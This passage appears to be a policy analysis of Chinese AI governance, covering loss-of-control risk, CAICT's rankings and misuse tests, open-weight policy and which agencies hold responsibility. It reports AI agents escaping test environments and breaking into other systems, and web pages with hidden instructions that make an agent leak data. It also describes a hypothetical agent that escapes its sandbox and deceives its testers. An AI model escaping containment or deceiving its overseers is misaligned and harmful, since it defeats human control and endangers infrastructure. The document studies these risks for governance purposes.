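But the criticism applies to only part of the article. The Five Eyes governments, which have no interest in keeping the Communist Party in power, gave a similar warning about AI and hacking. Scientists from several countries agreed in London that the danger to infrastructure was serious. Chen's concerns about biased algorithms and unclear responsibility are also common in democracies.

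The stronger objection is to the claim that China can always have both speed and safety. Constant adjustment works well for problems such as fake voices, where courts and regulators can learn from each case and tighten the rules. It works less well for a model that could help attack a power grid soon after its release, because the first case might be a disaster. Officials would need a reason to delay such a model before it harmed anyone, and neither Xi's image of the horse nor Zou's theory of adjustment provides one.

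## Whether a national security approach covers loss of control

Xi Jinping has told governments to guard against losing control of AI, and China's security doctrine tells officials to prevent disasters as well as fight enemies. Specialists disagree about how much protection this gives in practice. Some think the security approach put catastrophic AI risk on the leaders' agenda and gives the state the means to act. Others think the party's political security comes first, and that officials leave loss of control to experts and voluntary guidance.

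The disagreement is partly about words. Chinese writers have no established definition of "loss of control" in AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). They generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what a writer thinks needs controlling. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Webster agrees with Sheehan that "control" in Xi's July speech covers more than rogue AI, but adds that Xi would certainly want to avoid the disasters that safety researchers fear. Officials can easily extend such a broad term to new dangers, and they can also count better censorship of chatbots as progress on control.

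### The case that it does

People who take the first view start with the leaders' statements. Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven leaders and its most senior science official, spoke about AI at Davos in January 2025. According to Concordia AI, he called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate on a highway. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Dalian that humanity could lose control if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). Paul Triolo recalls for the Asia Society that after Xi's speech that July, a leading AI safety researcher joked that the remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

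The Straits Times concludes that the Chinese authorities consider loss of control over AI serious enough to plan for. Its evidence includes an expert commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The commentator wrote that the AI Safety Governance Framework's principle on loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

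The argument that the state has the means to address loss of control rests on its emergency powers. China's Emergency Response Law covers prevention, preparation and monitoring as well as the government's response once a disaster has begun, according to the discussion of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. In principle, officials could therefore start watching for dangerous AI without waiting for a general AI law. Webster also has no doubt that the government can stop a Chinese company from releasing a model, by legal or other means.

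The security approach has also brought scientists and security officials together. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab chairs the AI safety group of the standards committee TC260, and one of his deputies comes from a police research institute. Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks at the group's first meeting in March 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

### The case that it does not

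Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment has described "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading AI developers in China and the United States. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) replies that the party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do. It also argues that important parts of the official idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The group supports talks on catastrophic risk but objects that in China the word "safety" also covers the party's control of information.

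Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society, heard much the same from people close to the regulators. He also found that AI companies treated safety as compliance and largely left loss of control out of their priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. He advised foreign negotiators to talk about criminals and terrorists misusing AI, because proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress. His evidence comes from conversations with mostly unnamed people at one event, but some of them were well placed to know.

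Expert reports can give a misleading impression of official concern. In November 2025 about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes. They warned of risks to human survival and proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments. But the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety, so Concordia AI concluded that experts, not political leaders, were driving the discussion. Li's and Xi's speeches in 2026 weaken that conclusion about the leaders, though they did not change what companies have to do.

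One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026) took a view between these two, judging that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it.

### CAICT's ranking

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, also tests AI models. Its ranking of risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity appeared in a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025. Concordia AI summarizes the result:

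| Priority | Kind of risk | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Less severe, but likely and based on mature technology | Chatbots that leak data in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very severe, but unlikely in the near term and based on immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
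| Low | Limited in reach or still experimental | New applications at the proof-of-concept stage |

CAICT thus ranked a chatbot that leaks data above loss of control of AGI. This is ordinary risk management, since regulators with limited staff usually deal first with harms they can already see. But the criteria of maturity and likelihood overlap, so a danger from future technology is ranked lower twice for much the same reason. It would move up the list only as the technology arrived, which could be too late to prepare. CAICT's researchers seem to have recognized this problem, because they also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

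They wrote before two incidents in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The incidents show that models can already evade limits on their actions, so lesser forms of loss of control now belong among the risks of current systems, though neither incident was the loss of control of AGI that CAICT had ranked.

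The ranking is strong evidence that CAICT, a major state think tank, did not treat loss of control as urgent in late 2025. It is weaker evidence about the whole government, because CAICT does not answer to the CAC. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT has put more work into a risk it can measure, that of coding models helping people carry out cyberattacks. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

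When people without expert knowledge described the harmful code they wanted in words, the models produced working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real damage without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when testers used more advanced tricks. When testers gave them existing code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted in 53.7% of cases.

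A state-affiliated body therefore found serious weaknesses in leading Chinese models and published the figures, which supports the first position, at least on misuse. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT anonymizes most of its results, so a customer often cannot tell how a particular model did. The tests are also voluntary. Companies that take part in the 2026 round receive certificates, which rewards careful companies but does little about careless ones.

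CAICT's tests have touched on loss of control before. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. That newsletter also describes another CAICT report, written with people from the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. People in the Ministry of Public Security have evidently come across the idea, but one item on a list doesn't show that the police are working on it.

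The November report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This surprised Concordia AI, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about the importance of the subject. Three days after the report, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that called the combined risks of AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Catastrophic misuse does receive official attention, but how much varies a good deal between offices.

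### What frontier developers have to do

In an interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, reported by ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier AI models. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find out what dangerous things it will do. In her view, regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

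This is close to the second position, and it comes from someone who helped shape China's rules on generative AI. Companies largely decide for themselves whether to check their models for deception or attempts to escape. A duty to report dangers to the government is also of little use if developers don't test for them, for example by checking whether a model can copy itself.

*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Very few of them could be dangerous in the way that safety researchers fear, so regulators need a way to identify those few. The CAC's approval procedure selects models by their influence on the public, so it would cover a weak but popular chatbot and miss a very capable model kept in the laboratory.

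China's rules on AI agents come somewhat closer to addressing loss of control. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These aims are sensible, but asking developers to improve is much weaker than setting a standard and checking whether they meet it. Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has called for.

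Enforcement has followed older priorities. The CAC's 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI dealt mostly with content, data and unregistered models, and did not require officials to ask whether a developer could stop its own model.

AI companies outside China also have weak protection against loss of control. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report card by the Future of Life Institute, an American group that has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk. Its reviewers found existential safety to be the weakest category across the industry. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral. Because companies outside China share this weakness, the party's priorities cannot explain it.

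### Political requirements in safety standards

Politics does explain much of what Chinese companies test. CAICT compared foreign and Chinese safety tests and found that foreign tests tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with China's laws, policies and values.

One CAICT test shows how the two kinds of safety can conflict. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found that 6% of the reasoning processes involved sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk". Safety researchers want to read a model's reasoning because it may reveal that the model is planning to deceive someone. If a developer trained its model to keep sensitive subjects out of its reasoning, the model might also learn to leave out other things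 its overseers need to see. The test doesn't show that any company has trained a model this way, but a standard that treats reasoning as content to clean up would encourage it.

The political rules have also given China an approval procedure to which the CAC could add tests for deception or weapons knowledge. This is the best practical argument for the first position. But the CAC has not added such tests in the more than three years since the generative AI measures took effect. The existing tests also do little to prevent loss of control, because a model that reliably refuses to discuss Chinese politics is no easier to shut down.

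### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Most safety tests assess a model once, but Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks frontier models over time and gives each one a risk index in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the GPT and Claude families have kept low risk scores in all four areas, although they include some of the most capable models. The index must therefore reflect a model's safeguards as well as its abilities.

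That article, which predates the 2026 results, reports how far the highest index reached by any model rose in a year:

| Area | Increase in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

A record of this kind can only stay level or rise, so it follows the riskiest models rather than the typical one. The percentages are useful for comparing the areas, of which loss of control was getting worse fastest. They don't show how close any model is to causing a disaster.

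In its first report of 2026, released in May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may explain part of the increase.

The May report's results roughly fit the second position. Developers made progress on misuse, which regulators and customers worry about, and much less on loss of control, which no one makes them fix. But the platform also covers American models, so the results are better evidence about the industry than about Chinese policy. The platform's reception slightly supports the first position, because it shows that the authorities are willing to let people in China measure and discuss loss of control. Concordia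 AI launched the new version at the World AI Conference, and *People's Daily* and a Xinhua newspaper had already covered the original.

### Why Beijing allows open-weight models

Open-weight models are a hard test for both positions, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A government that feared catastrophic misuse or loss of control would want to examine the most capable models carefully before release.

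Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke about loss of control, and published the full weights on 27 July. Webster cites an American and British government analysis that found the best Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at offensive hacking. The analysis also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyber operations. Webster concludes that Beijing did not see the release as an unacceptable risk.

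According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The framework proposed more assessment of how security flaws spread from such models, a remedy Carnegie found unsatisfying.

The security doctrine itself gives reasons to publish model weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that government offices, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Open releases also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the models, and draw on developers around the world to make up for a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. By this reasoning,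 depending on someone else's closed model is a greater security risk than publishing the weights.

This also counts against the simplest version of the second position. If fear for the party's rule decided everything, open weights should have been among the first things restricted, because users can remove the political censorship. Webster thinks officials are confident they can handle this. People in China reach large audiences only through platforms that check their identity and monitor their posts, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. So the policy supports the second position's conclusion that loss of control does not drive decisions, but not its explanation. Economic strength and independence from the United States explain the releases better than political security does.

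Beijing may also be relying on China's lag behind the United States in AI. Chinese experts have told Webster that if advanced AI produces an extraordinary danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first, because the best open Chinese models are thought to be about six months behind. Chinese officials could then block the next domestic release. That plan works only if the danger becomes clear early. It offers no protection from models that are already public, and it gets weaker as the gap closes.

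Open weights have security benefits as well as economic ones. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, to investigate the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful. An outright ban on open weights would take such tools away from defenders as well as attackers.

Officials are considering limits on AI models, but neither of the following proposals is law. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier system proposed by Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University. Companies would register basic models, submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

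The Commerce Ministry has gone further than scholarly debate. It called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options up to barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, which suggests they were mainly trying to protect valuable technology from rivals. Restricting access could also keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it would not help if the developer itself could not control the model.

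### Observations that would separate the positions

Decisions that slow companies down or cost them money would be better evidence than more speeches, which would settle little because people on both sides expect leaders to keep making them.

| What to watch | If the security approach covers loss of control | If officials leave it to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The CAC requires tests for deception, self-copying and weapons knowledge | Required tests still deal with content and data |
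| Models in the laboratory | Rules apply to powerful models before release | The exemption for research and internal use remains |
| Dangerous behaviour in testing | Developers must report it, and officials can order a halt | Officials hear of it only if a developer volunteers it |
| Limits on open weights | Officials restrict models for the harm they could do | Officials restrict models for their value to rivals |
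| CAICT's priorities | Loss of control moves up after the incidents of 2026 | It stays at medium-low |

A legal power to halt development would be especially strong evidence that the national security approach covers loss of control. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed that the law let the central government suspend work on AI that poses an extreme risk, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. The government could probably stop a company today, but it has no published rule for when it should, so in the middle of a crisis officials would have to make the case for stopping a profitable model. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law, although a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on one.

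Some of the evidence may never become public, because Chinese regulators can instruct companies in private. Companies are also making changes on their own. In September and October 2026, AI Safety in China covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's work to stop agents from gaming their goals, and steps by Kimi to curb cyberattacks. If officials asked Z.ai to hold back GLM-5.3 because of its behavior in testing, that would be better evidence for the first position than anything Xi has said. If Z.ai held it back for its own reasons, the staged release would show only that Chinese developers are becoming more careful.

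## Who holds final responsibility for AI risk

The Chinese authorities have not publicly named a body with final responsibility for AI risk, and the Third Plenum left the choice of agency open. The main possibilities are that responsibility rests with the party's security bodies, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) helped by the ministries, with nobody in particular, or with Xi Jinping and the Politburo in person. There is a case for each, partly because "responsibility" can mean several things.

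| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the line | Deciding how much risk matters compared with growth | Xi's demand that AI stay under human control |
| Writing rules | Turning the line into duties for companies | The 2023 measures on generative AI |
| Handling an incident | Taking reports, stopping a system, coordinating agencies | An AI agent breaks into a power company's network |
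| Answering for failure | Losing a post, money or freedom when things go wrong | An official approved a model that later caused a disaster |

Final responsibility means having the last word in a dispute and answering for the result. If the Cyberspace Administration of China wanted to stop a company from releasing a model and the industry ministry wanted to allow it, the agency that wrote the rules might not be the one that decides, and the agency that decides might not be held accountable for a mistake.

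### The party's security bodies

The Central National Security Commission has a strong formal claim to settle such a dispute. It outranks the ministries and coordinates security policy across all fields, which now officially include AI. It can also reach the ministries through their party groups, without going through the State Council.

The main weakness of this answer is that it has little to do with AI in particular. The commission's best-known statement on AI is half a sentence from May 2023, and there is no public record of it deciding anything about a particular model, company or accident. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) talks about AI much more, but its WeChat posts have no legal force and it did not sign the 2023 measures. In an article, its minister, Chen Yixin, called for a platform to monitor AI risks, but press accounts of the article do not mention any claim that the MSS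 should run it.

Because of official secrecy, the public record is not enough to establish who holds final responsibility for AI risk. The commission may have given its own office final authority over AI without announcing it, but the lack of an announcement is not evidence that it did.

### Who leads the working group on AI safety standards

On 20 March 2026 the standards committee TC260 announced WG9, a working group on AI safety. Until then a group on emerging technologies had handled most of this work, along with subjects such as quantum computing. AI Safety in China lists WG9's five leaders, a rare indication of which agencies have a formal role in writing AI safety rules.

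| Position | Name | Employer | System it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Lab | Research |
| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team | CAC |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Industry ministry |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute | Ministry of Public Security |
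| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | Probably the MSS |

CNCERT has clear ties to the CAC, whose website lists it as the site's operator. The evaluation centre's affiliation is less certain. Foreign cybersecurity researchers have long described it as part of the MSS, and the description is common enough that it is probably right. But it comes from outside research, and the list of WG9's leaders gives no parent ministry for the centre, although it gives one for the police institute.

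If the researchers are right, two of the four vice-chairs come from security ministries. That is evidence that security agencies help write the rules, but not that they control them. The four vice-chairs look more like representatives of the main bureaucracies with an interest in the subject, one from each. The centre also has an ordinary technical reason to take part, because it tests the security of information technology.

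TC260's priorities for 2026 don't suggest that intelligence agencies are in charge either. They include grading AI applications, assessing how well organizations manage AI security, and services that imitate human companions. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou wanted to explore ways for countries to recognize each other's test results, which would require some trust in foreign evaluators.

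The group's membership is evidence about who writes rules, but it is weak evidence about who would decide whether to shut down a dangerous model. We also can't tell from the membership whose view prevails when the deputies disagree.

### The CAC and the ministries

The CAC has the best-documented role of any agency. It led work on the generative AI measures, approves chatbots, directs TC260 and receives reports of cybersecurity incidents. As the office of a party commission that Xi chairs, it also has more political weight than an ordinary regulator.

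The CAC also represents China on AI safety, at least in dealings with foreign regulators. On 18 November 2026 it met Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in Beijing. According to the CAC, department heads from both sides discussed AI policies and standards, safety and risk, and international cooperation, and agreed to work together more closely. The talks took place as leaders gathered in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit, where Xi met Donald Trump.

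The CAC has the least authority where frontier risk is greatest. Companies do not need its approval for models they keep in their laboratories. The Commerce Ministry, not the CAC, held the talks with companies about limiting foreign access to their best models. CAICT, which answers to the industry ministry, does the most visible official work on testing for loss of control.

CAICT expanded that work on 10 February 2026 with a second version of its AI Safety Benchmark. AI Safety in China reports that the new version covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness, misuse in dangerous fields and the safety of agents. CAICT announced tests on only some of these subjects for the first half of the year. Even a full set of results would leave a practical problem, because CAICT is under one ministry and an agency outside that ministry would have to act on any danger CAICT found.

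The CAC and CAICT may have a private arrangement on who holds final responsibility for AI risk. People from both help lead TC260's working group, so they have at least one regular place to talk.

### No single body for frontier risk

When OpenClaw, the "Lobster" agent, became a craze in early 2026, several agencies reacted within weeks. AI Safety in China gives the order of events:

1. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that some versions carried "relatively high security risks".
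2. In mid-March CNCERT warned of malicious plugins and of web pages with hidden instructions that could make the agent leak data.
3. About a week later the MSS published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that the agent could spread misinformation.
4. TC260 drafted a guide to using the agent safely, from installation to removal.

The head of the National Data Administration, part of the state planning system, also gave his view of how a good AI agent should behave. An industry alliance tested the cloud companies that host OpenClaw. No agency publicly took charge of the whole problem, and each dealt largely with the part closest to its usual work. This is the best evidence that China has no single body responsible for the risks of advanced AI.

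The overlapping warnings about OpenClaw suggest that no single agency has final responsibility for AI risk, but they are not conclusive. Agencies in many countries issue overlapping warnings about popular software, and OpenClaw had not caused a disaster that forced anyone to put one agency in charge. The overlap may have helped spread the warnings, since readers forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat. The CAC or a party body could have coordinated the warnings without saying so.

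Legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess open-source models and track their spread. They want a permanent risk assessment centre that brings together companies, safety experts and regulators. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law want legislation to settle who is accountable for extreme AI risks. Both proposals suggest that no existing body openly does this work.

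### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the obvious candidate for a specialist body. It describes itself as China's AI safety institute and appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, and finds that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions.

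The Association is a coalition of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The term "research network" (研究网络) in its Chinese name describes it better than the English name does. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua.

The China Center for Information Industry Development, another institute under the industry ministry, is a surprising member because it has done little international work on AI. It supports industry associations, including the one for semiconductors, and has a military-industrial business. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help, or may represent the development side of policy among members mostly concerned with safety.

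The Association's leaders told people that the government supported them. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not establish the Association's exact relationship with the government. Several of its experts certainly have access to officials, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, gives it scientific standing.

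The network lacked power at home. As of June 2025 it had no regulatory role and showed few signs of testing models itself, although some of its members did so separately. By working through a network, the government also avoided choosing one institution to lead on frontier AI. That may be sensible politics when several strong institutions are competing, but it means that the body with the most expertise on catastrophic risk cannot give companies orders and depends on officials listening to it.

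### Who spoke for China in the AI talks with the United States

The people a government sends to talks on AI risk may also indicate who is responsible for it. China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. A second round never took place.

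Xi and Trump agreed to restart talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the two countries' economic and trade teams had been discussing AI before the visit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Few details had emerged by the next summit. Shortly before that summit, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that some past efforts had turned into an airing of grievances.

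On 20 September the economic teams met in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names Vice-Premier He Lifeng as head of the Chinese delegation, and Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) adds that the trade negotiator Li Chenggang was with him. They met with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. A Commerce Ministry spokesman later called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

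The Foreign Ministry seemed to have taken a smaller role since Geneva. On 28 September its spokesman said China was willing to keep in touch with the United States through the dialogue, Xinhua reported. On 8 October a Bloomberg journalist asked when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking "the competent department" on the Chinese side but did not name it, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻.

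The public evidence therefore suggests that He's economic team and the Commerce Ministry represented China at the New York talks. It does not show that the CAC, the MSS or the Central National Security Commission attended. However, lower-level officials whose names are not public continued the meetings the next day, and they could have included experts from any of those bodies.

Beijing's choice of representative is weaker evidence of who holds final responsibility for AI risk than it might seem. He is Bessent's usual counterpart in trade talks, and Beijing may have sent him because Washington sent Bessent. Few people would conclude from Bessent's attendance that the US Treasury has final responsibility for AI risk in America. The choice does suggest that Beijing was content to discuss AI alongside tariffs and investment. Greer said that the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips,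 although China has wanted to reopen those more than anything else.

### Who would run the incident channel

In New York, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Within a week, the two governments agreed on a channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the channel on 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, but did not name a Chinese agency to run it.

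The two governments described it in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the main difference is that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In November Bessent added that he expected the countries to exchange testing methods and have a direct way of sending alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

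EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

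That danger makes the choice of agency important. The CAC would be a natural operator because companies already report network incidents to it. The Foreign Ministry has embassies and experience with urgent messages, and He Lifeng's team has a relationship with Bessent. The MSS could judge whether a foreign government was involved, but American officials might hesitate to share technical details with a spy agency, and its staff's work would give them reason to suspect an attack. These are guesses based on the agencies' ordinary work, and the two governments may already have settled the matter privately.

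### Xi and the Politburo in person

Xi Jinping has the strongest claim to final authority over AI risk. He leads the Politburo and chairs both the Central National Security Commission and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which the CAC serves. If the two commissions disagreed about an AI model, he would settle the dispute. He has also set the official line on AI.

Military AI is the clearest example. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Fudan University, Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The CAC and the MSS could not make such a promise because they do not command the armed forces, whereas Xi does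 as chairman of the Central Military Commission. However, the account of the Shenzhen agreement comes from Bessent, who gave it to an American television channel.

Xi Jinping has the final say on AI risk, but the same is true of almost every important subject in China, so it explains little about AI in particular. The public record contains general instructions from him but no decision to release, delay or stop a particular model. He and the Politburo cannot follow hundreds of models, so they depend on people below them to notice problems and report them.

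Despite his authority, Xi may not have to answer for a failure. Chinese voters cannot remove him, and the officials who would investigate a disaster work under him. He could still lose standing within the party, but outsiders would struggle to see it. The Politburo's discussions are secret, so outsiders also cannot tell whether other members have ever challenged his approach to AI.

### Tracing one incident upward

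A hypothetical case shows the limits of the published arrangements. Suppose a Chinese company is testing a new AI agent in its laboratory. The agent escapes the test environment, breaks into a provincial power company's network and cuts off electricity to a city for several hours.

| Step | What would happen | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer notices and tries to stop the agent | **Inferred.** No published rule requires it to show in advance that it can |
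| 2 | The power company reports the break-in within one hour | **Documented**, for operators of critical infrastructure |
| 3 | The developer reports to the CAC's provincial office within four hours | **Documented**, if it knows that its agent has damaged a network |
| 4 | The provincial office passes the report to the CAC in Beijing | **Documented**, for the most serious cybersecurity incidents |
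| 5 | The CAC coordinates the response with the police and the industry ministry | **Documented** for cybersecurity incidents in general, inferred for an AI agent |
| 6 | Local officials and energy authorities restore power | **Partly inferred.** Emergency plans cover accidents, but none is known to deal with an AI system that is still active |
| 7 | The MSS checks for a foreign attacker | **Inferred** from its work in counter-espionage |
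| 8 | The CAC reports to the party leadership, and Xi or a commission decides whether to halt similar models | **Inferred** from their rank |
| 9 | China alerts the United States | **Inferred.** The channel exists on paper, but its operator and threshold are unknown |

The lower half of the chain of responsibility is fairly clear because the agent attacked a network, and China has had an emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents since 2017. The plan makes the CAC the coordinator, gives the police and the industry ministry their own tasks, and allows for a special national command in the worst cases. It is the strongest evidence that the CAC would handle an incident, but it was written to deal with hackers and computer viruses, years before companies had AI agents.

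The chain of responsibility becomes uncertain when officials face a decision the plan does not cover. They may need to know whether other copies of the agent are running, or whether the developer's competitors have built models with the same fault. Halting all of them would be expensive, and the industry ministry might object. No published rule specifies who would settle the dispute or how quickly.

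A small change to the case could stop the chain from starting. If the agent deceived its testers and gave one of them accurate instructions for making a dangerous virus, but never left the laboratory, the deadlines for reporting network incidents probably wouldn't apply. The developer might tell the CAC, the science ministry, the health authorities or nobody. Such a case supports the view that no single body is in charge of frontier risk.

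### Who would answer for the failure

Punishment would probably begin close to the accident, with fines under the Cybersecurity Law and perhaps compensation ordered by a court.

The party's own 2017 rules on responsibility for cybersecurity, published in 2021, hold party committees and party groups responsible for their organizations or regions, and name each one's leader as the first person responsible. In the hypothetical case, the party secretary of a state-owned power company could be held responsible for failing to protect its network, even though another company built the agent. The rules are much less helpful in deciding who is responsible for letting the developer test such an agent, because no agency had to approve the test.

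After explosions at Tianjin's port killed 173 people in 2015, Chinese courts jailed dozens of officials and company managers. An AI accident could well end the same way, with the heaviest penalties for the developer's managers and for officials who had missed warnings. The leaders who had told them to develop AI quickly and safely would judge whether they had done so.
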